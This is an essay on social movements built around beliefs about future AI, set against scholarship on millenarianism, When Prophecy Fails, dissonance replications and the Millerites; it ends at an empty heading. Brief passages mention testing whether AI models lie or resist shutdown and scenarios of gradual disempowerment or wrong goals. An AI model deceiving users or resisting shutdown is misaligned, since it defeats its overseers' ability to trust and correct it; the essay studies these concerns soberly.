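# Movements built on beliefs about future AI: how they mobilize people and how they fail

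## Movements about future AI and the study of end-time beliefs

Since about 2000, several communities have formed around beliefs about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the world. Some members expect it to end disease, scarcity and perhaps death, while others expect it to kill everyone. Historians and sociologists of religion have studied groups with expectations on that scale since the 1950s. Their findings bear on what draws people into such groups and what makes the groups split, turn violent or lose their members.

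The rationalist community grew from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and from LessWrong, the web forum he founded in 2009. Many rationalists think that AI far smarter than people could arrive soon and wipe out humanity, and they urge one another to reason carefully about the danger and, where possible, to work on reducing it. Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members choose causes by evidence and calculation. Many of them rank AI among the gravest dangers, and the movement asks people to give a share of their income, often a tenth, or to devote their careers to its causes. Both networks supply people to the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, policy workers, funders and activists who try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. This community mainly asks people to make that work their career.

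Campaigners who want to stop AI development fear its consequences and ask supporters to take risks, such as joining street protests and hunger strikes. The Zizians, a small group that grew out of the rationalist community, shared this fear and demanded almost total commitment from members. Investigators link the group to six deaths. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, believe that developing AI as fast as possible will do great good, and they mainly argue for this and build technology. Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered, expected AI to become a kind of god and proposed to worship it.

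### What makes a movement millenarian

Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval Christian uprisings, gave the classic definition of millenarians as people who expect supernatural agencies to bring the faithful a collective salvation on this earth. They expect it to come soon and suddenly and to transform life totally. In *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger (2024) broadens Cohn's definition, noting that some groups expect a heavenly or less than total salvation, and that some do not think of its agents as supernatural. Her definition still requires belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation, free of "the unpleasant limitations of the human condition", brought about by a divine or superhuman agent acting alone or with human help.

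An agent can be superhuman without being supernatural. *New Religious Movements*, an encyclopedia entry, counts believers in flying saucers as millennialists even though they expect natural laws to govern the great change. A superintelligent machine would clearly count as superhuman in this sense. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a British research centre, also includes secular political movements. As a working definition that covers the AI cases, a millenarian movement is a group that expects an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, for good or ill. The phrase "for good or ill" makes this definition broader than Wessinger's, which requires salvation.

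Wessinger divides these movements by how they expect the transformation to come. In catastrophic millennialism, humanity is in decline, and a superhuman agent will destroy the present world and build a new one for the elect. In progressive millennialism, people improve society according to a divine or superhuman plan until they reach salvation. She warns against reading "progressive" as "gradual" or "peaceful". Annie Besant, the Theosophist leader whose life suggested the category to Wessinger, thought the New Civilization was imminent, though a Korean Confucian movement in the same category expects to reach its goal slowly, through etiquette camps for children. Mao's Great Leap Forward, during which about thirty million people starved, also counts as progressive millennialism in this scheme.

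Two further types of end-time belief are relevant to movements about AI. Avertive apocalypticism is the belief that catastrophe is coming but that the right action, whether prayer or violence, can prevent it. The folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls it avertive millennialism when believers also expect salvation afterwards. Jacqueline Stone uses "managed millennialism" for the belief that salvation is near enough for each person's effort to count, but not so near that people neglect work or family.

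### Where beliefs about AI fit

Believers in a benign singularity, the theorized moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, fit the progressive type well, and e/acc partly fits it. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes an early e/acc website that pledged "to preserve the light of technocapital". For a secular movement, this comes close to a superhuman plan.

Most people who expect AI to kill everyone are not catastrophic millennialists in Wessinger's sense, because that type expects an elect to survive the destruction and inherit what follows. In Yudkowsky's scenario nobody survives, but he thinks people can still prevent it by law, so avertive apocalypticism is a closer match. An effective altruist who wants to delay superintelligence until it is safe, and then expects it to bring a vast flourishing, is nearer to avertive millennialism. The many people who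 hold such views while keeping up a mortgage and an ordinary career resemble Stone's managed millennialists.

Many views about AI fit none of these types. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is an outspoken optimist, but according to the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, he expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, which is a large change but well short of a total one. Some more pessimistic researchers describe slow damage with no decisive moment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, cites the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. Similarly, a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and takes a job to lower it does not expect the world to end.

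### Believing, acting, belonging and lasting

Holding a belief about future AI, acting on it, belonging to a group, and the group's lasting are different things, and one often occurs without the others. Talk of "AI doomers" or "the AI cult" tends to blur these differences.

People who share a belief about future AI can draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both early to take seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across the full range of tasks. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI, but Yudkowsky wants companies to stop building AGI. Explaining why people believe in a cause therefore doesn't explain mobilization, which means getting them to give it their time, money or careers,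 or to take personal risks for it.

Action doesn't imply membership either. RNS reported that the 20-year-old man charged with attempted murder after a firebomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026 had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. He had also frequented an anti-AI chat server. AI safety proponents overwhelmingly denounced the attack. Whether he belonged to the movement depends on whether it includes everyone who adopts its ideas or only people who recognize one another as members. Members can also disagree. Brennan describes parties in the San Francisco Bay Area where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

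Some of the clearest cases in which a belief and its group did not end together are much older. Besant spent years promoting a young man named Krishnamurti as the coming World Teacher. In 1929 Krishnamurti dissolved the order that had formed around him, in her presence, but she went on believing in him until she died in 1933. By contrast, the Panacea Society, a community in Bedford, England, that awaited Christ's return, left assets that outlasted its believers. Its last member died in 2012, and Geraci and Robinson (2019) recount in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that its property and money passed to a charitable trust that does local good works.

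### How movements fail

Three kinds of failure recur in the AI cases. One is schism, in which part of a movement leaves and forms or joins a rival that claims the same founding purpose. For example, a group of researchers left OpenAI because they thought it was too careless about safety, then founded the AI company Anthropic.

Radicalization is the process by which a person or group comes to accept or use violence for a cause. Wessinger stresses that most millenarian groups never become violent. Among those involved in violence, she finds three situations. Fragile groups, such as the one at Jonestown in 1978, face internal stress and outside pressure until members turn to violence to preserve their most important goal. Revolutionary movements set out to overthrow the existing order. Assaulted groups are attacked because outsiders think they are dangerous, so their members need not have radicalized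 at all. A group can pass from one situation to another. Wessinger thinks the Branch Davidians, whom federal agents assaulted twice near Waco, Texas, in 1993, became a fragile group only in their last minutes. She also finds that some police and officials think in the same black-and-white terms as the believers they confront.

Disillusionment is the loss of belief in a movement's claims, leaders or methods, whether or not the person leaves. In *The Demise of Religion*, Stausberg, Wright and Cusack (2020) distinguish disengagement, a weakening of activity, belief and commitment, from disaffiliation, a fall in the number of adherents. Members can become less active and committed for years while the size of the movement stays the same.

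Any of these can end a group, either by dissolution, in which it disbands, or by absorption, in which its people, aims or resources pass into something larger. The historian Eric Hobsbawm suggested that the millenarian hopes of southern European peasants were absorbed into socialist and communist parties, which organized them through committees and officials. A group can also turn into something quite different. The Process Church of the Final Judgment, founded in 1966, changed its name repeatedly and by 1984 had become an animal sanctuary, which Stausberg and colleagues class as transmutation. The difference between dissolution and absorption matters for AI movements, because a group whose members have all taken jobs in companies and government offices may seem to have ended even though its ideas are influential.

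### The dispute over whether these beliefs are religious

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) made the best-known academic case for the comparison. Geraci identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies fit to live in it. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil think the mind can be separated from the body, as software can from hardware. They consider biological brains slow to learn and, worse, mortal. They look forward to a world of pure computation, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", and expect people to enter it by uploading their minds into machines.

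Geraci's parallels closely fit the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil. They don't automatically apply to the beliefs of a researcher who tests whether a chatbot deceives its users, because that work doesn't require believing in the Mind Fire.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studies mood more than doctrine. In Geraci and Robinson's summary, she finds that anxiety underlies both hopes and fears about AI. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI can be seen as "a millenarian project" because its ultimate goal, a machine as intelligent as a human, always seems to lie in the future. That description fit AI better during its decades of slow progress than it does in 2026.

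Greg Epstein, humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, sees a resemblance to religion throughout the technology industry. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he argues that people evolved religious patterns to cope with anxiety about death and the future, and that an atheist industry keeps reinventing them. His favourite example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. Epstein calls this AI hell. He anticipates the objection that nobody means such things literally, and responds by citing Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon Transhumanist who says the resurrection of the dead and the singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon shows that a person can hold religious and singularity beliefs together, but he is weak evidence about LessWrong's readers, whom Epstein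 himself describes as almost entirely atheist.

The sharpest version comes from the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who in 2023 coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hope to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology, and Torres sees the next three movements as growing out of that hope. Longtermists make the far future a key moral priority. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the pair's own summary, traces the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Torres, a former transhumanist and self-described "ardent apostate", calls the bundle a secular religion with room for a "clash of eschatologies", which makes doomers and accelerationists rival believers in the same religion. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest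 AI Dreams and Nightmares* grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but treats the ideology as no less integral to the AGI race. Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, goes further and argues that extinction warnings hide reactionary aims. She asks why the companies don't shut their systems down if the danger is real. That is a fair question for a chief executive, but it doesn't count against Yudkowsky or the protesters, who are calling for that shutdown.

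Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told RNS that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit it. Brennan concedes some kinship with Andreessen, saying "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran." But Brennan objects to being lumped in with him, since one side expects AI to be something like the internet and the other expects either extinction or immortality.

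A more basic objection to the religious reading is that evidence can settle many claims about AI. Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to them, and laboratories can test whether a model lies or resists shutdown. Some eminent scientists also hold them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen denies that the doomers deserve this defence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument: extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and the feared AI is a contradiction, clever enough to destroy the world yet liable to be derailed by a software bug. He has a point about the final step, since nobody can test extinction by experiment. But the steps leading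 up to it can be tested, and a very capable system can still pursue the wrong goal.

Even if the label fits, it does not show that the movement's beliefs are false, because people can reach a true belief for bad reasons or hold one too fervently. CenSAMM notes that liberal political writers have used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the left and right as fanatics. Similar language has appeared in the AI dispute. On the day of the attack on Altman's home, Andreessen wrote of "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and attached a photograph of Charles Manson.

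### What the comparison can and cannot show

The history of religion can't tell us whether AI will transform or destroy the world, because that is a question about machines. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay on the doomer scenario, calls superintelligence "quasi-magical" and then immediately lists dates that people have predicted for the apocalypse. Such a list is a fair warning about human overconfidence but weak evidence about AI. A date derived from scripture carries no information about machine learning, and the list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

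Older movements can show how people with similar beliefs behave. *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 study of a flying-saucer group, made famous the question of what believers do after disconfirmation, when a predicted event plainly fails to happen by its stated date. The comparison may also help people recognize errors of judgment. *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* argues that techno-utopians and techno-pessimists share older millennialists' tendencies to overrate or underrate catastrophic risks and to slide into fatalism. It also argues that knowing these biases makes it easier to pick out the well-grounded assessments. Used this way, the comparison allows that some of the warnings may be right.

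The study of end-time beliefs cannot supply reliable odds for how a movement will turn out. Stausberg points out that enthusiastic insiders and curious outsiders document how religions begin, but little is known about how they end. The groups that scholars can study therefore over-represent those that lasted or ended spectacularly. Wessinger built her three categories from groups that had already become involved in violence, so the categories describe how those groups became involved, but not how many others with similar beliefs and troubles never did.

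## The 1954 flying-saucer group and the dispute over what it showed

The best-known claim about failed prophecy is that it makes believers more fervent. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 study of a flying-saucer group near Chicago by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. If the claim holds generally, a missed forecast should strengthen a movement. But Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used the researchers' own notes to argue that the group dropped its prophecy and broke up.

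### What Dorothy Martin predicted

Dorothy Martin was a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park with an interest in Theosophy and other occult teachings. She believed that beings from other planets, one of whom claimed to be Jesus, sent her messages by telepathy. She wrote down many of the messages by automatic writing, in which an outside force supposedly moves the writer's hand. In 1954 she met her two most important followers, Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State's student health centre, and his wife Lillian. The Laugheads were former Christian missionaries who ran a discussion group on saucers and the occult in East Lansing, Michigan, and they spread Martin's messages there.

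The messages eventually predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would pick up Martin's followers the day before. Charles Laughead sent out press releases in August and September. Festinger's team said that it learned of the group from a local newspaper story. The three men and several paid observers then joined the group, all pretending to believe. By late December newspapers were mocking the prophecy, and Michigan State had dismissed Laughead for promoting it too aggressively.

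To prepare for the journey, the followers who gathered at Martin's house on 20 December had practised a password ("I left my hat at home"), made passports out of stamped envelopes and removed all metal from their clothes. Several times Martin told them to hurry outside because a saucer was about to land in the back yard. None came, and some people gave up and went home. Early on the morning of the 21st, Martin wrote down a new communication, the "Christmas message". According to the message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The group had mostly refused interviews until then, but when Martin suggested telling the press, the others eagerly agreed. They announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope that the aliens would still come, but none did.

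Within weeks the members had scattered. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of confinement in a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight accusations of insanity to keep custody of their children.

### Why failure was supposed to produce recruits

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts contradict each other, and it pushes them to resolve the contradiction. Charles Laughead had lost his job over a flood that never came. He could resolve the conflict by deciding that Martin was wrong, but then he would have lost the job for nothing. He couldn't pretend that the flood had happened, but he could accept an explanation for why it hadn't, which would be easier to believe if other people believed it too. On this theory, believers recruit others to reassure themselves.

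Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected this only under five conditions. The person must hold the belief with deep conviction and must have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it. Such an event must then happen, and the believer must recognize that it refutes the belief. The believer must also have the company of others who share the belief. They thought the same process could account for the Millerites, a Christian movement that outlived its prediction of Christ's return in 1844, and for the Sabbateans, Jews who kept faith in a supposed Messiah after he converted to Islam. They hinted that it might also explain the first Christians.

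To support their prediction that a failed prophecy would lead to more recruiting, Festinger and his colleagues had to show that the group recruited little before the failure and more afterward. They reported that Martin's followers made one brief effort at publicity in August and September 1954 and then became secretive. Their main evidence that the failure set off recruiting was the group's approach to the press on 21 December.

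### Recruiting before the date

Kelly, a political scientist by training, doubts there was a quiet period. He compared the book with the saucer magazines of the time and with a box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which the archive unsealed in 2025.

*Roundhouse*, a saucer magazine, printed Charles Laughead's first letter in September 1954 and a second one in October, although *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the first letter's more than fifty recipients had published it. The first letter also announced a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings, and according to the researchers' notes, Laughead was trying to recruit a possible publisher who often visited the group. Martin had placed an article in *Mystic Magazine* about a saucer she claimed to have seen in 1918, and a clipping of it survives among Festinger's papers. She also had religious reasons for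 seeking an audience. In messages she recorded in April and May 1954, the aliens told her to look for followers and "spread the news".

The notes about teenagers are especially hard to reconcile with a secretive group. Martin complained that the local police were following her because of her work with high-school students, and she told observers that her job was to gather new followers until the cataclysm. Festinger and Schachter described "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids", a long session in which Laughead and a follower they called Bertha pressed five visiting boys to accept that they were among the elect. Laughead told the boys that only 144,000 people would be saved and added, "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?"

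Kelly also found that the book treats similar events differently. In early December, a man came to the house to sell cemetery plots, and Martin and another follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to him. The book places this visit in the period of minimal recruiting. On 18 December, an Air Force sergeant called, and Martin lectured him for more than an hour and a half. The book presents this as an example of how hard the group was working for converts.

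A defender of the book could point out that the sergeant came after the saucers had first failed to arrive, so the believers had already been disappointed once. The same defense would apply to Riecken's remark, also from 18 December, that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing". Kelly objects that the authors shifted their timeline to suit the data. If any missed appointment can count as the failed prophecy, it is hard to say what behavior would count against the theory. The magazine letters and the messages from the spring are better evidence for Kelly because they came months before the December appointments.

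Still, most of this recruiting consisted of writing articles and letters and warmly welcoming callers. Riecken noted that nobody had gone "out on the highways and byways" to find converts. The group may well have sought more publicity after 21 December than before, but Kelly has an ordinary explanation, which is that members were no longer busy preparing to leave Earth and had time to respond to mocking newspaper coverage. His evidence rules out the dramatic turn from secrecy to preaching that made the book famous.

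### Brother Henry and the other observers

Festinger and his co-authors presented themselves as observers who had tried to influence the group as little as possible. But according to their own notes, Riecken became one of its spiritual authorities. At a November meeting the members sat meditating until he arrived, and Martin then asked "Brother Henry" whether he had a message for them. Shortly before the expected flood, she told him he was God's favorite son. Riecken wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message.

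Riecken intervened when it could most damage the study. When no saucer had come by the early hours of 21 December, he pressed the members to admit that the prophecy had failed, and he mocked the first new message with which Martin tried to save it. He then walked out, and Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied at length that he had given up nearly everything and cut all his ties. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. "I have to believe." Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in tears, brightened and began writing the Christmas message.

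Laughead's speech is close to a textbook statement of dissonance: he says he must believe because he has given up too much to stop. He may have felt that way without any prompting, but he said it to comfort a man he took for a spiritual superior, who had asked him for comfort. Kelly goes a bit far in saying that Riecken drove the Christmas message. Martin had already offered one explanation before Riecken rejected it, so at least some of the urge to rescue the prophecy was her own. Nobody can know whether she would have reached a version that satisfied the others or whether the group would have broken up that night, because Riecken, a researcher, had supplied both the doubt and the reassurance.

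The paid observers strengthened the belief too. Elizabeth Williams got into the Laugheads' circle by recounting an invented dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and she later faked automatic writing for another woman in the East Lansing group. Martin took the sudden appearance of such people as independent confirmation of her prophecy. This mattered a great deal in so small a group, where the authors and their observers made up a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

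The most serious ethical breaches involved the Laugheads' children. Charles's sister feared that the parents would neglect them and asked for a social worker to visit. When a psychologist from the university came to the house, Williams intercepted her, revealed her own role as a covert researcher, and told her to stop the inquiry and check the story with her boss. A university administrator who knew about the study then told the psychologist to drop the case. After the flood failed to arrive, the eldest daughter wanted to fetch her parents from Chicago, and Williams and a second observer, Frank Nall, invoked one of Martin's space beings to keep her in Michigan. Kelly also told a journalist that the researchers had once briefly broken into Martin's house through a back door. Bunk's *It's One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*, an extract from the journalist's article,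 notes that Kelly left this incident out of his paper.

At least one piece of the book's evidence looks invented. As an example of belief that survived the failed prophecy, the book describes a believer called Mark who kept a sealed box of Martin's papers and would not open it, even to retrieve his own documents, for fear of breaching the seal. But according to the notes, Riecken had sealed the box with a magical "Seal of Protection" and given it to Don Salzman, one of the paid observers.

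### What the believers did afterwards

In 1955 Martin told the editor of the saucer magazine *The Saucerian* that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She later renamed herself Sister Thedra and taught in California and the Southwest, where she gained new followers who accepted her contact with aliens. After her death, her followers compiled her teachings in 24 volumes, none of which defends or even describes the 1954 prediction or the Christmas message. Her editors wrote that they had little understanding of what happened in those years. If Martin still believed that her group had saved North America from a flood, it is hard to see why she kept this from students who would probably have believed her.

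Kelly calls the 1955 interview a recantation, but The Debrief rightly considers that too simple. Martin was reinterpreting the prophecy more than admitting an error. Charles Laughead, whom the saucer magazine also interviewed, suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Dissonance theory would predict this kind of reinterpretation. It would also predict that Martin and Laughead would try to convince the magazine's readers, who were about as receptive an audience as they could hope for, but they did not.

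The evidence on the Laugheads is weaker. Kelly found no formal recantation by either of them, so he relies on the absence of the prophecy from their later writing and statements. He cites an article on alien footprints that Lillian published in February 1955, which mentions neither Martin nor the flood, but she could have written it before the flood was due. In May 1955 the couple waited for another saucer, this time on the word of a different medium, and they later joined Martin in Latin America to study psychic messages from space. They apparently gave up on the date but kept almost all the beliefs that had made it plausible to them.

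Kelly grants that the other members went on believing for up to several days, and according to the book, one of them, "Edna", was still writing to Martin for messages in January. But an observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no recruitment. Even by the book's account, much of the commitment was shallow, with only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing counted as heavily committed.

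A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who "believed completely" in the messages. Kelly takes the contrast as proof that Festinger misrepresented the facts in one of the two books. The accounts do conflict on how strongly the group believed at first, but they conflict less than Kelly suggests on what happened after the prophecy failed. Kelly quotes Festinger as writing that the group's conviction did not seem to waver, but in the fuller quotation that Bunk gives, Festinger limits the claim to "those persons who had met the disconfirmation together", which would exclude people who had already walked out.

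*When Prophecy Fails* blames the group's end on its members' legal troubles and speculates that more effective believers might have spread the faith. Kelly blames the failed prophecy instead. Police attention, a custody case and the threat of commitment to a mental hospital all came within days of the failure, so it is impossible to tell from this case alone how much each cause contributed.

### Replies to Kelly

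Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was "a bit narrow". He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to saucers after the failure. Kelly's paper contains an answer. Festinger and his co-authors suggested that the Millerites should have given up Miller's prediction when Christ failed to appear, but never that they should have given up Christianity. By that standard, a lasting belief in flying saucers doesn't count as belief that survived disconfirmation. This reply is fair on the book's own terms, but Gulyas's point is important for anyone who wants to know what becomes of a movement's members, because a person can abandon a forecast and a group without leaving the subculture that produced them.

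In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, the psychologist Harmon-Jones, a prominent dissonance researcher, responds to a New Yorker article that used Kelly's findings to ask whether dissonance is real. He points out that the theory never implied that belief always intensifies after a failure or stays intense forever. That is true, but it only partly defends the 1956 book, because its authors chose this group as one that met their conditions. *Moral Dissonance, Cognitive Dissonance, and the Measles*, from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, defends the concept with a newer example, the reactions to a measles outbreak.

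Christian scholars received Kelly's work most warmly. They had reason to dislike *When Prophecy Fails*, which implied that their religion began as a way of coping with disappointment. *When the Book about When Prophecy Fails Fails*, in Christian Scholar's Review, calls the study a case of "academic deception and misconduct". It contrasts Martin's followers with the early Christians, who travelled, suffered persecution and died for their message.

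The misconduct is well documented, but Kelly's further conclusion that every major claim in the book is false and that the authors knew it is not. The notes show that they hid how much they had interfered, and they may have made up the story of Mark and the box. However, Riecken seems to have taken Laughead's speech as a genuine confirmation of the theory, which suggests that he saw what he hoped to see. The case can no longer serve as evidence that failed prophecy makes groups recruit. It is also poor evidence for the opposite rule, since the observers had interfered with the group before it dissolved. Kelly's argument that failed prophecies are often fatal to groups has to rest on his separate survey of other groups.

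### Dissonance theory without the saucers

The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on Martin's group, because much of its support comes from laboratory experiments. In the most common design, called induced compliance, students write an essay in favor of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and simply instructs the others to write. Students who chose to write cannot blame the experimenter for the essay, so they should feel more dissonance and shift their opinions further towards the essay's position.

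Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and used data from 3,822 of them in the main analysis. They modeled the experiment on a 1983 study that had only ten participants per condition and reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. The table gives their results on nine-point scales.

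| Condition | How free participants felt to decline | Support for the unpopular policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Essay for the policy, no choice offered | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Essay on other topics, free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 |

Participants felt freer when the experimenter offered a choice, but the choice made no difference to their opinions (an effect of −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Arguing for the policy made people about a quarter of a standard deviation more favorable to it than writing about something else did.

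Dissonance may still play some part in that second result. People who argued against their own opinion reported more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote the neutral essay. Yet among those who had chosen to write, the more uncomfortable participants ended up less favorable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort drove the change. Perhaps participants persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments.

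Critics, including Harmon-Jones, objected that people in the "no choice" condition had still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that researchers had read nine earlier studies as support for the theory even though people in that condition had reported feeling even freer. They agreed that one failed design does not disprove dissonance, but they were more worried about the older literature. Earlier experiments of this type had averaged about 17 people per condition, when detecting an effect of typical size takes about 86, and none had registered its plan in advance.

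So the theory has lost much of the support it drew from its proponents' favorite experiment, though other designs remain, and Harmon-Jones counts many studies in their favor. None of this settles what disappointed believers do, because a student who spends five minutes defending higher fees has given up nothing, while Laughead had lost his job. A successful replication would not have shown that Martin's group recruited harder, and the failed one does not show that people never cling to a belief because of what they have sacrificed for it.

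### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky proposed a different explanation for why groups might grow more fanatical after a shock. In his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, he suggested that when a prophecy fails or a scandal breaks, the more skeptical members, who had been restraining the others, leave first. The average conviction of those who remain is then higher, even if nobody has changed their mind. He compared this to how physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest.

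A group's average conviction can rise when its doubters leave, even if nobody who stays changes their mind. Suppose ten members have levels of conviction from 1 to 10, with an average of 5.5. If the three least convinced leave, the average among the other seven rises to 7. Those seven may then become more extreme because they hear only from one another. The first effect assumes only that doubters leave sooner, but the second is a claim about persuasion and needs separate evidence.

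Yudkowsky's examples included the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. Many left when her affair with her deputy Nathaniel Branden came out, and the institute that carries on her work was reportedly more fanatical afterwards. He also described a transhumanist mailing list that shifted to the political left after a few members insulted its libertarians until most of them quit. He concluded that a group should tolerate a dissenter until well after expulsion seems justified, because once the oddest member has gone, somebody else becomes the odd one out. The idea caught on among rationalists and effective altruists. In December 2022 a post on the EA Forum argued that effective altruism was probably going through the process then.

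Yudkowsky took one of his illustrations of evaporative cooling from *When Prophecy Fails*, in which a member walks out as soon as the saucer fails to land. Kelly reports that several lightly attached people did drift away as the deadlines passed, but the members who stayed did not harden into a lasting core, as his account would predict, and the group soon dissolved. Festinger did write that at least two people with mild doubts seemed utterly convinced after the failure. Even if this is accurate, it would be evidence for dissonance rather than evaporative cooling, because those two had changed their minds.

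Yudkowsky also assumed that groups often come back stronger after a prophecy fails, but the later field studies that Kelly cites mostly found otherwise. Without that assumption, evaporative cooling no longer explains a well-established pattern. It can still happen in any group if enough people leave, those who leave are more moderate than those who stay, and the group survives their departure.

Those conditions often don't hold. The members with the best prospects elsewhere may leave first, whatever they believe, and sometimes the most zealous leave because the group has become too cautious for them. A group can also become stricter even when hardly anyone leaves. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs Current Example*, a 2011 LessWrong post, discusses a polygamist Mormon sect that reportedly banned sex until its leader, Warren Jeffs, got out of prison. Only about 1 percent of the members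 had left. Removing the least convinced person out of a hundred barely changes the group's average level of belief, so an order from the leadership is a more likely cause. To tell these processes apart, a researcher would have to record members' beliefs before a shock, then compare those who left with those who stayed, and check how the beliefs of those who stayed had changed.

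## Groups that set dates for the end of the world, and how many survived

Dorothy Martin's flying-saucer group never had more than a few dozen followers, and it broke up within weeks of its failed date. But many scholars of new religions believed that groups usually survive such failures. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, wrote that groups do not generally break up after a wrong prediction, and that times of testing tend to strengthen them. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome is the end of the group. The disagreement is partly about what counts as survival, and the best-known case, the Millerites, can be cited for either side.

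### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, used a verse in the Book of Daniel to predict when Christ would return. The verse says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took the sanctuary to be the earth, read each day as a year, and counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king authorized the restoration of Jerusalem. This gave 1843, and he expected Christ between March 1843 and March 1844. After that period passed, his followers noticed that the calendar has no year zero, so the result should have been a year later. They settled on 22 October 1844, the Day of Atonement by one reckoning of the Jewish calendar.

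Melton puts the number of Millerites at about 50,000. According to *American Millennialism, Millerites, and Cognitive Dissonance*, a set of university course notes, the steam-driven printing press played a major role in the movement. The notes also report that believers thought planting or even harvesting crops showed a lack of faith, and that money was a liability.

On 22 October, the Adventists of Port Gibson, New York, waited until midnight in a barn belonging to their leader, Hiram Edson. At dawn some of them went home. Edson led the rest in prayer, and they persuaded one another that God would show them their mistake. Then they went out to comfort other disappointed believers, but did not try to find new ones. On the way, it occurred to Edson that Christ had just entered the inner room of the sanctuary in heaven, where he had work to do before coming to earth. On this reading Miller's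 arithmetic was right, and nobody on earth could check what had happened in heaven.

The movement split over how much of Miller's teaching to keep. Some believers set new dates, and a group that expected Christ in 1854 became the Advent Christian Church. Others decided that Christ would come soon but at an unknown time. Those who accepted Edson's answer became the Seventh-day Adventists. Miller admitted he had been wrong about the date but kept expecting Christ's return until he died in 1849.

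Miller's movement broke up after the world failed to end on 22 October 1844, but one of its smaller fragments, the Seventh-day Adventists, later grew into a worldwide church. *When Prophecy Fails* had claimed that the movement virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, and Melton objected that there are several million present-day Millerites. When the Adventists organized as a church in 1863, they had about 3,500 members, equal to 7 percent of Miller's 50,000 followers. Almost all of the millions joined after that, and the church they joined set no date.

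### Jehovah's Witnesses

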